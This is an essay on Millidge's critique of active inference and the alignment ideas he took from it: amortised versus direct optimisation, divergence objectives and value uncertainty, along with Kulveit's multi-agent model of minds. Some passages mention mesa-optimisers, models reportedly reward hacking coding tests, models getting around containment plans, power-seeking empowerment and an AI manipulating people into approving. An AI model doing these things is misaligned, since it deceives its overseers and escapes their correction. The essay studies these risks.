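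The replacement that Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley propose has a problem too. Their "free energy of the expected future" measures the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it prefers. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020), another of Millidge's papers with Tschantz, uses the same objective and says that agents using it will "necessarily show identical epistemic behaviour" to agents using expected free energy. But in the coin example it is zero under both plans. The new objective includes the same information gain as expected free energy, but it also rewards observations that are unpredictable even when the agent knows the state, and this reward for the random signal exactly equals the information gain from looking. Millidge seems to have identified a real gap in the theory but not quite filled it. In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration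 in probabilistic objectives for control* (2021), Millidge, Seth and Buckley turned the idea into a general distinction between evidence objectives and divergence objectives.

The coin example also leaves out the most common reason for wanting information, which is to use it later. If the agent could bet on the coin after looking at it, looking would raise its chance of winning from one half to one. An agent that cared only about winning would then look without any bonus for information, provided its planning allowed for what it was about to learn. The 2020 calculation can't capture this because it treats each moment separately. Millidge and his co-authors suspect that a principled account of exploration would need to link the moments together. They also say their result is no argument against using expected free energy in practice, and that a better justification may exist in the continuous-time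 version of the theory.

### The verdict in 2024

By 2024 Millidge thought active inference had yet to show a clear practical benefit. A reinforcement learning researcher who wants better exploration can add a bonus for information gain to an existing algorithm. Active inference draws on many specialised methods for Bayesian inference, but he thought training a neural network to approximate the answer usually worked best in practice. He still thought the theory was a good way to understand decisions, and he praised attempts to scale up more structured generative models that could learn more efficiently.

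Millidge had also come to think that the neuroscientific evidence for active inference was quite weak, and he now preferred to study the brain's algorithms from the bottom up. In the 2020 comparison with control as inference, he and his co-authors had written that implementations of active inference were "supported by considerable empirical evidence". Authors often put such claims in introductions without much thought, but this one suggests that he changed his mind. He doesn't say which experiments he has in mind, so this is an informed opinion that carries less weight than his mathematics. The replies that follow concern the mathematics and the engineering and don't address it.

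### Deriving expected free energy from physics

Friston had tried to ground expected free energy in physics before Millidge's paper came out. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) considers a system that eventually settles into its characteristic range of states. Friston shows that expected free energy, averaged over what the system will sense, is an upper bound on the surprise of its "autonomous" states, meaning its internal states and the states through which it acts. This is compatible with Millidge's finding that expected free energy is usually a lower bound, because his finding concerns the surprise of observations. Millidge and his co-authors said in a footnote that the physical approach moves the problem elsewhere. Someone still has to explain why an agent should minimise the quantity from which the derivation starts.

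Friston, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues developed the approach in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022). They ask which paths are most probable for a class of systems they call conservative particles. Under certain constraints, the improbability of an autonomous path equals its expected cost minus its expected information gain. This has the form of expected free energy. The most likely paths of such a system "will look as if they are maximising expected information gain".

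This reply addresses only one of Millidge's three criticisms, the one about expected free energy. It does offer an explanation of where the information term comes from, rather than only defining it. Millidge said in 2024 that the existing derivations were either wrong or assumed what they set out to prove, but he also said that he knew the literature as it stood in 2020 and 2021, so his remark may not cover the 2022 paper. But the paper's result depends on the constraints. It describes how certain physical systems would appear to behave, and an engineer has no guarantee that a robot will be one of them. Agent designers still add the term as an assumption. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), for example, says that planning emerges from "placing priors over paths to minimise expected free energy".

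### Curiosity as a prior

A group at Eindhoven University of Technology gave a more direct answer. de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, prove that an agent can plan by expected free energy while minimising only variational free energy, as long as its designer adds some extra factors to the generative model. They call these factors epistemic priors. One of them gives more weight to states that produce predictable observations:

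P̃(s) ∝ exp(−H[Q(o | s)])

H is the entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Of the other two priors, one favours plans that keep many future states open, and the other favours observations that teach the agent about the fixed parameters of its model. With all three priors, variational free energy becomes the average expected free energy of the agent's plans plus a penalty for changing its beliefs.

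In the coin example, we can count whether the agent has looked as part of the state. If it has looked, its observation is fully predictable from the state, so the entropy is 0 and the weight is 1. If it hasn't, the entropy is ln 2 and the weight is ½. The agent's prior therefore makes looking twice as likely as not looking, and ln 2 is the same 0.69 nats as before. The theorem is correct, but the agent looks because someone gave it a prior that favours looking.

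These priors are also strange because they depend on Q, the belief that the agent is still working out. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) acknowledge this in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, a later version of the paper with experiments. They say that they constructed the priors to produce expected free energy, and that the computer has to find a belief consistent with the priors it generates. In their tests, it did so reliably.

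Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, rewrite the same objective as ordinary variational free energy plus a few entropy terms. They list several kinds of inference, including planning as inference, that differ only in these extra terms. This largely supports Millidge, because it puts active inference and its rivals in one family, as he had, and identifies the drive to explore as an addition to the standard objective. Kenny (2025), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, goes further and drops expected free energy. Kenny uses a single divergence for both perception and action, which is close to what Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley wanted from their replacement.

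The Eindhoven group also worked on scaling. In the T-maze, a standard test of whether an agent looks for information, a reward lies in one of two arms and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which. Even with five locations and four time steps, a full table of the agent's beliefs about the future needs 180,256 numbers. The group broke the beliefs into one piece per time step, so the number of values needed grows in proportion to the length of the plan instead of exponentially. The computational demands of Nuijten and Lukashchuk's version still grow with the square of the number of states, which they consider a serious limit. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the epistemic priors to agents that learn the parameters of their own models.

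The 2026 experiments compare the full objective with two objectives that lack the epistemic priors. One is similar to an older method called KL control and lets the agent assume good luck. The other corrects for this assumption. In the T-maze, the agent with epistemic priors visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes, while the other two never visited the cue and succeeded about half the time. In a second maze, where moves could fail and the agent could settle for a safe but smaller reward, the agent with epistemic priors succeeded every time. The agent with only the correction succeeded in 17% of episodes, and the agent with neither always took the safe option.

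The group concludes that epistemic priors are necessary for reliable information-seeking. This is true of the objectives they compared, but they didn't test a planner that cares only about reward and takes into account what it will learn along the way. In the T-maze, such a planner should also visit the cue, because the cue shows which arm holds the reward.

Their third test was DoorKey, in which an agent that sees only the nine squares around it has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents with and without the priors each succeeded in 89% of 100 episodes, but the one without them took fewer steps on average, 27 against 31. The agent that assumed good luck succeeded in only 4%. These results cast some doubt on an earlier result by Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2025), in *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization*, where agents with epistemic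 priors beat KL-control agents on two grid-based tasks. Part of that advantage may have come from dealing with luck properly rather than from curiosity.

### AXIOM

The most impressive practical result came from VERSES in May 2025. *AXIOM* describes an agent that learns simple video games from screen pixels without using neural networks. Tschantz was among the researchers who worked on it.

AXIOM has four parts, each of which sorts data into clusters. The first groups pixels into objects, and the second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape. The third describes motion as a set of simple patterns, such as falling or bouncing. The fourth learns how objects affect one another and which situations lead to reward. When no existing cluster explains what just happened, the agent adds a new one, and every 500 frames it tries to merge clusters it doesn't need. To plan, it simulates many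 sequences of actions and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy, which combines predicted reward and information gain.

The team tested AXIOM on ten games of their own, with 10,000 steps of play in each. They compared it with two strong deep reinforcement learning systems: BBF, which learns the value of actions directly, and DreamerV3, which learns a model of the world and plans with it. The table gives the average total reward over ten runs. The last column gives the results for a version of AXIOM that ignores information gain.

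| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

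AXIOM beat both rivals in six games, tied with the better one in two, and lost to both in Cross and Drive. The paper's text says AXIOM did at least as well as its rivals in every game, but the paper's table contradicts this. The leads in Bounce and Impact are small compared with the variation between runs, but those in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt are large.

AXIOM is also small, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, against 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It updates its model in 18 milliseconds per step, while BBF takes 135 and DreamerV3 takes 221. But planning adds 252 to 534 milliseconds, so in total AXIOM is slower per step than BBF, which doesn't plan.

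This is a real answer to Millidge's criticism about scaling. His agents had matched deep reinforcement learning by borrowing its networks, whereas AXIOM beat it in several games with the kind of structured model that he had called promising. But the rival systems improved when given more than 10,000 steps, and the team designed the games around a few simple objects that move smoothly and seldom interact, which is what AXIOM assumes about the world. The researchers acknowledge that they built in these assumptions by hand, and say that AXIOM would need a way to learn them to play harder games such as Atari or Minecraft. VERSES has since given up its research, so another group will probably have to find out whether the design can handle those games.

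AXIOM doesn't weaken the other two criticisms. It plans by simulating the future and choosing the best result, with a bonus for information, and a reinforcement learning researcher would recognise this method. The bonus mostly didn't help. The version without it scored higher in eight of the ten games, and beat both rivals in nine. Many of these differences are within the variation between runs, but removing the bonus raised the score in Cross from −68 to −7. The researchers explain that the bonus sends the agent into situations that are informative but lower its score. It might make up for this over a longer game.

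Most of AXIOM's advantage seems to come from how it models objects. When the team stopped it from merging clusters, its score fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt. Merging lets the agent generalise from single events. After a ball has hit the bottom of the screen in a few places, the agent predicts that it will lose points wherever the ball hits the bottom. A designer could give the same ability to an agent that doesn't use expected free energy.

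## Which ideas did Millidge bring from active inference into alignment?

By 2024 Millidge thought active inference had little to offer engineers, but he believed that studying it had taught him things useful for alignment. In *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024), he names two distinctions, one between direct and amortised optimisation and one between evidence and divergence objectives. He says active inference led him to them "indirectly", and that both come from understanding reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference. He also claims that many alignment problems come down to an AI estimating its uncertainty badly, especially uncertainty about its goals. Versions of all three ideas appear in his writing from 2020 and 2021, before he had a job in alignment.

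### Direct and amortised optimisation

Direct optimisation means searching for the best answer to the case at hand, as a planning algorithm does. Amortised optimisation means learning a function from past solutions that outputs an answer without a new search. The term "amortised" comes from accounting, because training takes a lot of computation but that computation is spread over every later use.

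The game of Go shows the difference. A program that uses tree search starts from the current board, tries out moves and the opponent's replies, and picks the move that leads to the best positions. This takes a lot of computation at every turn, because the board has 361 points and there are about 17 billion ways to play the first four moves. A policy network learns from a large number of games and then gives a probability for each move in a single pass. If someone changed the rules so that the player with less territory won, the search program would play differently on its next move, while the network would keep choosing moves suited to the old rules until someone retrained it.

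The strongest Go programs combine the two. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players, uses one network to pick out promising moves and another to evaluate positions without playing them out. Considering only five moves at each turn would leave 625 sequences to check over four moves, instead of 17 billion.

Millidge's version of the distinction dates from July 2020. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, start from control as inference, in which the agent assumes that it does well (O = 1) and infers its actions. They call direct optimisation "iterative inference" and write the two objectives as

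Iterative: θ* = argmax over θ of E[ln P(O = 1 | τ)] + H[q(a; θ)]

Amortised: φ* = argmax over φ of E_D[ E[ln P(O = 1 | τ)] + H[q_φ(a | s)] ]

Here τ is a sequence of states and actions, and the entropy term H keeps the actions somewhat random. In the first line, θ describes the actions for one situation, and the agent has to work it out again for each new situation. In the second, φ is the weights of a network that turns any state s into actions. E_D averages over a dataset of situations, so the same weights have to work for all of them.

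To help find new algorithms, the paper sorts existing ones by whether they use iterative or amortised inference, and by whether they infer a whole plan or only a policy for the next step. Most planners are iterative and infer plans, while most reinforcement learning without a model of the world is amortised and infers policies. Few people had tried amortised plans, which the paper compares to the fixed sequences of movements that biologists observe in animals. A companion paper, *Control as Hybrid Inference* (2020), combines iterative and amortised inference in one agent. In his thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge adds that amortised methods generally give worse estimates than iterative ones.

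### What Millidge concluded about safety

The alignment version is a forum post that Millidge wrote at Conjecture in late 2022, *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. It drops plans and policies and applies the distinction to AI systems in general. In slightly tidied notation, its formulas are

Direct: θ* = argmin over θ of KL[q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ)]

Amortised: φ* = argmin over φ of E_D[L(θ*, f_φ(x))]

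Now x is a problem, θ is its solution, f_φ is the network, and L measures how far the network's answer is from a known solution.

A reader objected that the first formula isn't a proper divergence, because it compares a distribution over solutions with a joint distribution over problems and solutions. The reader was right about the notation. But written out, the formula is E[ln q(θ) − ln p(x, θ)], which is variational free energy with the solution in place of the hidden state. Millidge was defining direct optimisation with the central formula of active inference, without calling it that. The reader also pointed out that the definition doesn't need this formula. Direct optimisation can mean choosing the available action with the lowest loss.

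Millidge's main conclusion is that the two kinds of optimiser fail in different ways. With enough computing power, a direct optimiser can find a strategy unlike anything it has done before, and its designers control only its goal. Much early writing on alignment concerned this kind of system. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with unlimited computing power.

An amortised optimiser learns the distribution of solutions in its training data. More computing power helps it model that distribution more accurately, but doesn't take it far beyond the data. If the data make dangerous behaviour very unlikely, a more accurate model should therefore be safer, and the main danger is that it generalises wrongly. Its designers can influence it through the data as well as the reward. Millidge thought this might let them give it a "general fuzzy notion of 'human values'".

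Some people hoped to solve alignment by asking a future language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explained the solution. Millidge replied that a model trained on today's internet learns what today's internet is likely to contain, which is people guessing about the solution, and that a better model would imitate those guesses more faithfully.

Millidge expected the first human-level AI to rely mostly, but not entirely, on amortised optimisation, as he thinks people do. People act on autopilot in familiar situations and plan when a problem is new and important. He said he was still very uncertain about this.

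### How other writers used the distinction

LessWrong automatically lists nine later posts that cite Millidge's, the latest from March 2025. He wrote at least four of them. The others include one on AI and wisdom with "amortised optimisation" in its title, and one arguing that well-behaved language models don't guarantee well-behaved systems built from them. Several readers said Millidge's post named something they had already been thinking about. One had called it "deliberation and reaction", and another referred to a spectrum from "optimisers" to "controllers". So he probably provided clearer terms for an idea already in circulation.

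Another commenter connected the distinction to experiments. A reward model is a network trained to score answers as people would. A developer can use it directly, by having a language model write many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, or amortise the search, by training the language model until its first answer tends to score well. Both methods eventually find answers that score well without being good. The commenter reported that the rate at which this happens follows a different mathematical curve for each method. This is some evidence that the distinction matters in practice, at least for this kind of failure.

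The distinction also helps with a long argument over whether reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward, because both sides can be right about the systems they have in mind. Millidge later commented that common training methods give a model habits that earned reward in the past, while tree search and AIXI choose actions for the sake of reward.

### Objections

A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that does its own optimisation, possibly towards a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. Millidge discussed mesa-optimisers in a postscript. He thought it would be hard for powerful search to develop inside the networks of the time, because search usually needs many repeated steps and branches, while those networks passed information through a fixed number of layers.

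A commenter thought Millidge was too confident, because nobody knows what architecture direct optimisation requires and large networks can compute many different functions. Language models also imitate people who plan, so they may do something close to planning internally. Another commenter answered that a network could appear to pursue a goal while only applying habits that worked in training. Behaviour alone can't show which is happening, because a good enough set of habits can produce the same moves as a search.

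A mesa-optimiser is a direct optimiser that develops inside an amortised one. A hand-written chess program is also a direct optimiser, though nobody trained it to search. So another objection, that "direct optimiser" is only a new name for "mesa-optimiser", isn't quite right, but it does expose a weakness. Millidge's reassuring conclusions hold for a trained network only if it contains no direct optimiser, and people who worry about mesa-optimisers want to know whether it does. The critic who raised the objection also pointed out that one can describe any system as modelling some distribution, so the description doesn't make a system harmless.

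The objection that has held up best is that Millidge assumed the dataset stays the same as computing power grows. One reader noted that in reinforcement learning, developers use extra computing power mainly to give the agent more experience. An agent that explores enough will come across the strategies a direct optimiser would find, including the unwanted ones, and learn them as habits. Removing the unwanted strategies from the data could be as hard as stopping a search from finding them.

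### Reasoning models and agents

The reasoning models and agents of 2025 and 2026 are hard to classify as either direct or amortised optimisers. Developers use reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model to work through a problem in text before it answers. The model may try an approach, find a mistake and start again, which is a search for the answer to that particular problem. But a trained network writes every step, and it also learned in training when to check its work and when to give up, so the model has amortised the skill of searching. An agent goes further by running code, looking at the result and changing its plan.

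Millidge partly foresaw this. He described asking a language model to reason step by step as a "very basic" form of direct optimisation, and warned that mesa-optimisers could form when a model reads its own earlier output. The fixed number of layers doesn't limit this kind of search, since the model can write more text. Some readers also expected people to build planners on top of language models, with the model suggesting a few options and the planner choosing among them, much as in AlphaGo.

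His safety conclusions fit these systems less well than they fit models that only learned to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data, and its developers reward whatever passes a test. In a later comment, Millidge wrote that companies "definitely" train models with tools such as Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This training can reward a correct proof that no person has written, so the argument about the textbook from 2100 doesn't apply to it. No comparable program exists for checking a solution to alignment, so the argument still partly applies there.

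By April 2025 Millidge had begun to think about reward hacking, because the leading models were reportedly starting to do it in coding tasks. He contrasted them with models produced by pretraining alone, which were easy to align. This fits his own theory. Like any amortised optimiser, a model that has learned to cheat on tests has learned a distribution of solutions from its data, but in this case nobody selected the data for good behaviour.

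The two terms are still useful for describing parts of a system, but one can no longer put a whole system into one category and conclude from this that it is safe.

### Evidence and divergence objectives

The second distinction came from Millidge's attempt to find out why expected free energy rewards gaining information. In their 2021 paper on information-seeking, Millidge and colleagues give the agent a desired distribution over outcomes, P̃(o), and define two ways of pursuing it:

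Evidence: maximise E[ln P̃(o)]

Divergence: minimise KL[P(o | a) ‖ P̃(o)]

P(o | a) is the distribution of outcomes the agent expects if it takes actions a, and E is an average over it. With an evidence objective, the agent makes preferred outcomes as likely as possible, which is equivalent to maximising expected utility, whereas with a divergence objective it makes the outcomes match the desired distribution.

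Suppose the desired distribution gives outcome A 70% and outcome B 30%, and the agent can produce them in any proportion.

| What the agent produces | Evidence (higher is better) | Entropy | Divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | −0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| A 70%, B 30% | −0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| A 50%, B 50% | −0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Always B | −1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

Always producing A scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 on the evidence objective, the best possible score. The 70/30 mix scores −0.61 because the agent sometimes produces B. But the mix matches the desired distribution exactly, so its divergence is zero, while always producing A has a divergence of 0.36. In every row, the divergence equals minus the evidence minus the entropy, so minimising divergence is the same as maximising evidence plus entropy, and the entropy term favours varied outcomes.

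Millidge and his co-authors suggest that this could explain probability matching, a puzzle in psychology. When one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the second about 10% of the time. They then win 82% of trials, although always choosing the first would win 90%. An agent that minimises divergence would behave the same way if its desired distribution over the two options were 90/10. But that is a strange thing to desire, and if a person simply wants to win nearly every time, minimising divergence also means always choosing the better option. So the paper shows how to describe probability matching in these terms, but doesn't explain why people would have such a desired distribution.

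### Softer optimisation

Millidge applied the idea to alignment in a November 2022 blog post, *Don't argmax distribution match*. He wanted to address Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people or machines optimise for it. An AI that looks for the single highest-scoring outcome is likely to find one where the score is wrong. Millidge proposed turning the reward into a desired distribution and having the AI match it. If many outcomes are acceptable, the AI will then give each a serious chance instead of always pursuing the one that scores highest.

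Millidge explains this with the difference between the mode of a distribution, its single most likely point, and its typical set, where nearly all the probability lies. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only about 3 in 10¹⁶. Almost every real sequence contains about 70 heads. An AI that maximises would aim for all heads, while one that matches the distribution would produce a typical sequence. He also notes that many imagined catastrophes, such as a universe full of paperclips, have very low entropy, so an objective that rewards variety disfavours them.

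One limit of the approach is that the two objectives become the same when the desired distribution has a sharp peak. If A had 99.9% of the desired probability, always producing A would have a divergence of only 0.001. The sharpness of the peak depends on the temperature, β, in the conversion P̃ ∝ exp(r/β). Someone has to choose β, which controls how much differences in reward matter. With β = 1, a reward difference of 0.85 between A and B gives the 70/30 split. Multiplying both rewards by ten gives A more than 99.9%.

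Making the distribution broader is also risky, because there are usually more ways for things to go wrong than right. If there is one good outcome and a million bad ones, each with a reward 10 lower, each bad outcome gets only 0.000045 times the weight of the good one, but together they get 45 times its weight. An AI that matched this distribution perfectly would produce the good outcome about 2% of the time. Its designer could fix this by making the reward gap larger, but that would bring back the sharp peak and the reliance on getting the reward right.

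Developers already use a divergence objective when they train language models on human feedback, usually by maximising reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. This is equivalent to matching a desired distribution in which the original model's probability for each answer is multiplied by exp(r/β). Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when the reward contains errors. If very large errors are extremely rare ("light-tailed"), relaxing the penalty can lead to arbitrarily good results. If they are more common ("heavy-tailed"), some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. Whether matching a distribution protects against Goodhart's law therefore depends on how the errors are distributed, which developers may not know in advance.

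The 2021 paper contains another warning, though Millidge doesn't treat it as one. It shows that a version of the divergence objective includes empowerment, a drive to keep options open and gain control over what happens next. Empowerment helps an agent explore. But alignment researchers often worry that AI systems will gather options and control for themselves, so this drive is awkward in an objective intended to make them gentler.

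Other researchers soften optimisation by limiting it. Jessica Taylor's quantiliser takes a distribution of ordinary actions and picks at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth, so no action can become more than ten times as likely as it was originally. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests setting this limit according to how reliable the AI's description of its goal is. Millidge argues that divergence objectives are a good way to formalise such methods. This works for the quantiliser, whose desired distribution is the original one restricted to the top tenth.

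Of Millidge's ideas, this one most plausibly came from active inference, since he found it while trying to derive expected free energy. But the mathematics wasn't new, because KL control already minimised a divergence of this kind.

### Uncertainty about goals

Millidge's broadest claim is that many alignment failures come from an AI ignoring or misjudging its uncertainty. On this view, an AI that fills the universe with something worthless has treated a guess about its goal as certain. He wrote in 2024 that "sensible uncertainty calibration" can resolve such problems. An AI is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right.

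He had made a similar proposal in September 2020, in *Safer Value Learning Through Uncertainty* (2020). An AI that learns what people value shouldn't settle on one value function V and maximise it. It should keep a probability for each candidate and choose the action that maximises the average:

E[V(world)], averaged over P(V | observations)

Suppose an AI thinks there is a 1% chance that what people really value is the number of smiles. It could cover the planet with tiny artificial smiles. This plan scores 100 if people value the number of smiles and −1,000 under every other possibility the AI considers. The average score, weighted by probability, is −989, so the AI doesn't carry out the plan.

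Millidge saw that averaging can fail. If the smile function rates the same result at 1,000,000, the average becomes +9,010 and the AI goes ahead, even though it believes there is a 99% chance of disaster. He suggested using the median instead of the average, or giving each value function a fixed number of points to distribute. The median would prevent the disaster here, but it could ignore a 40% chance of catastrophe. He also proposed that the AI should become very uncertain in situations far from its training data, and do nothing when it is very uncertain. He admitted he had no proof that any of this would work in general.

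The most serious problem, which alignment researcher Abram Demski raised in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, is that the AI also needs the right uncertainty. Choosing the highest expected value is clearly best if the true value function is drawn from the distribution the AI uses. If the true function isn't among the AI's hypotheses, Bayesian reasoning no longer guarantees that the AI's confidence is well calibrated. Demski also doubts that averaging over value functions gives an AI much reason to compromise between them, since it can sacrifice one for a large gain on another.

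A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme for new alignment researchers, worked through the issue in 2023. Its *AISC Team Report: Soft Optimization, Bayes and Goodhart* treats the score an AI sees as the true value plus an error:

U(a) = V(a) + E(a)

Even if the errors average out to zero, choosing the action with the highest score tends to select one with a large positive error. An AI with ideal beliefs corrects for this. For example, if values and errors both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, an action that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. The team also simulated cases in which some actions have much larger errors than others. In these simulations, the expected true value fell back towards the average at very high scores, so an AI with ideal beliefs would avoid the highest-scoring actions.

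A real AI can only estimate these ideal beliefs. When it maximises expected value under its estimate, it is maximising a stand-in for what people want, so Goodhart's law applies again one level up. Adding uncertainty about the estimate only moves the problem up another level. The researchers still hoped that the first level of Bayesian reasoning would reduce the damage. But the AI may have no reliable way to correct its beliefs about values after release, and the most attractive actions are often those for which its designers have the least data. In those cases its behaviour depends heavily on the prior they gave it.

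A commenter on the report defended the Bayesian view, arguing that every Bayesian method needs a good prior and that such methods often work well anyway. The commenter thought researchers should look for priors cautious enough to limit how badly things could go, and pointed to work on cautious reinforcement learning. This is a reasonable programme, but pursuing it means giving up the claim that calibration solves the problem. It also faces a practical difficulty. In a reply to a reader of his post on direct and amortised optimisation, Millidge said that deep learning models are manageable because they throw away most of their uncertainty and keep only a single best prediction.

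Better uncertainty about human values wouldn't prevent every failure, because an AI might know exactly what people want but have learned to pursue something else.

The idea comes naturally to someone trained in active inference, where every quantity is a probability distribution, but it doesn't depend on Friston's theory. Demski and the AI Safety Camp team discuss it using ordinary Bayesian decision theory.

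### The reply to William Ratoff

In 2022 Millidge responded to a paper by William Ratoff that argued predictive processing would make AI much easier to align. Ratoff reasoned that if a predictive processing agent learns from a record of human behaviour in which people mostly act decently and nobody has taken over the world, it will expect to behave the same way. He concluded that a superintelligent AI of this kind would probably be safe. He also argued that the first superintelligent AI may well be of this kind, since the brain seems to work by predictive processing.

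Millidge accepted most of the argument but rejected the last step. An AI that only tried to match the record of human behaviour would act like an average person, even if it could see how to seize power. But he thought nobody would build a superintelligent AI that only imitated humans, because people want such an AI to do things that humans can't.

He also thought Ratoff had misunderstood what predictive processing implies about goals. The theory describes how an agent reduces errors, but not which two things the agent compares. An agent that compares its predictions with its sensory data learns to model the data, while one that compares the actual state of the world with a desired state acts to bring about the desired state. Researchers who build agents based on the theory use the second comparison, with a fixed prior as the goal. Ratoff presented predictive processing as an alternative to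 the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI could combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Millidge replied that it is an example of the thesis, because a designer can put any goal into the prior.

The argument about goals is sound, and it depends on knowing active inference well. The reply to Ratoff's claim that the architecture itself favours good behaviour depends on the point about fixed priors. In this case, knowing active inference gave an alignment researcher a reason not to rely on it for safety.

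Millidge's claim that an imitator would be "generally useless" was too strong. A model that has learned from many kinds of people can imitate an expert when the situation calls for one, and language models trained mainly to predict human text turned out to be very useful. But their developers then added reinforcement learning to make them better at completing tasks, which is roughly what one would expect from Millidge's argument.

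### Choosing the training data

If an AI that learns from human behaviour gets its standards from the data, developers can try to improve the data. Millidge proposed two ways to do this. The first, in a post on Millidge's LessWrong profile, was to remove research on alignment and machine learning from training data. A model that has not been trained on researchers' plans for testing and containing it should be less able to get around those plans. The second, from May 2024, was to use synthetic data. As developers generate more of their training text, they can decide which values and behaviour it shows.

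Both proposals have drawbacks. If developers remove material about alignment from the training data, the model can't help much with alignment research, and an agent with internet access can look that material up. Choosing good pretraining data also doesn't control what a model learns later from its own attempts at a task.

The proposals fit Millidge's account of amortised optimisation, in which a system's behaviour depends on the solutions in its data. But he took that account from variational inference, which machine learning researchers were already using to train generative models in 2013. Neither proposal uses free energy, fixed priors or information gain, and someone who had never heard of Friston could have made both. Active inference is at most a distant source for them, in that it led Millidge to study variational inference. His later work probably mattered more for the second proposal,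 since by 2024 finding good data was part of his job at Zyphra.

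## What did Jan Kulveit and his Prague group take from active inference?

Jan Kulveit moved ideas in the opposite direction from Millidge, taking up active inference as an alignment researcher and staying in alignment. *Jan Kulveit*, a profile by MATS, which trains alignment researchers, lists a physics doctorate from Charles University in Prague and a research fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre where he worked on alignment and existential risk. His physics training helps explain why active inference appealed to him. He told Filan that people would have a better chance of aligning AI with something like a "physics of intelligent systems" than with a lot of rules of thumb, and he sympathised with active inference as an attempt to develop such a physics.

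### A mind made of competing parts

Kulveit described what he had taken from active inference in a 2018 LessWrong post, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*. He warned readers that he had no formal training in cognitive neuroscience. He wrote the post partly because he was annoyed by the common assumption that a human mind is a unified whole that roughly maximises a utility function (a score for every state of the world).

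In Kulveit's model, the brain's predictive hierarchy has limited computing power and contains many subprograms, each of which tracks one variable. A subprogram predicts that its variable is in a desirable state, and when it isn't, the prediction error creates a need to act. One subprogram might track hunger and another social status, which takes far more computation. Their predictions often conflict, so what a person does depends on how the subprograms compete and bargain. Kulveit treats them as small agents, simpler than the "subpersonalities" of some psychologists but more complex than a logic gate.

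He guessed that genes feed a reward signal into this system through the body. When someone recognises a lion, the body releases chemicals, and the brain senses the change and turns it into an emotion. He later told Filan that animals regulated themselves with chemicals in the blood long before any had large brains. When evolution added a general predictive network, he said, the easiest way to make it useful was to connect it to these older control circuits.

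In the discussion under the post, Kulveit said he was 95% confident in predictive processing as an account of perception, but only 60% confident in active inference as a basic mechanism of the brain. He gave 80% to his own addition, which connects the theory to the idea of a mind made of many agents. Friston explains motivation by an organism's need to stay within a limited range of states to exist, and Kulveit gave just 10% to this being the complete explanation. So he was borrowing selectively from the start, and he thought the theory was weakest on goals, which matter most for alignment.

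### What this means for learning a person's values

Some alignment researchers want an AI to infer what people value from what they do and say. In Kulveit's model, this is harder because goals and beliefs aren't separate. Someone who strongly predicts that they will fail and suffer may act in ways that bring this about, since that reduces their prediction error. An AI that treats actions as evidence of desires would conclude that they want to fail. Kulveit later told Filan that people seem, by design, to have trouble telling what they wish for from what they expect. For example, someone who hopes to see a friend may mistake a stranger for the friend. Kulveit thinks this difficulty could explain many of the biases psychologists list.

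Competition between the parts causes a different problem. Suppose three equally strong parts of a person rank three ways to spend the evening:

| Part | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work | Exercise | Rest |
| 2 | Exercise | Rest | Work |
| 3 | Rest | Work | Exercise |

If the person decides by majority, work beats exercise, exercise beats rest, and rest beats work, so no utility function can represent these preferences. An AI that asks "work or exercise?" and then offers the winner against rest will conclude that the person wants to rest. If it starts with "exercise or rest?" and offers the winner against work, it will conclude that the person wants to work. An AI that can choose its questions can therefore get any of the three answers.

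It is also unclear what it would mean to align an AI with such a person. The AI could aim for whatever the person ends up approving of, but then it has a reason to manipulate them into approving. It could learn a model of the whole mind, conflicts included, but giving that model more computing power might benefit some parts more than others and so change the balance between them. Kulveit also worried about methods that consult only the conscious, talking part of the mind. That part spends much of its effort justifying behaviour to other people, so an AI might learn society's rules from it and miss much of what the person wants.

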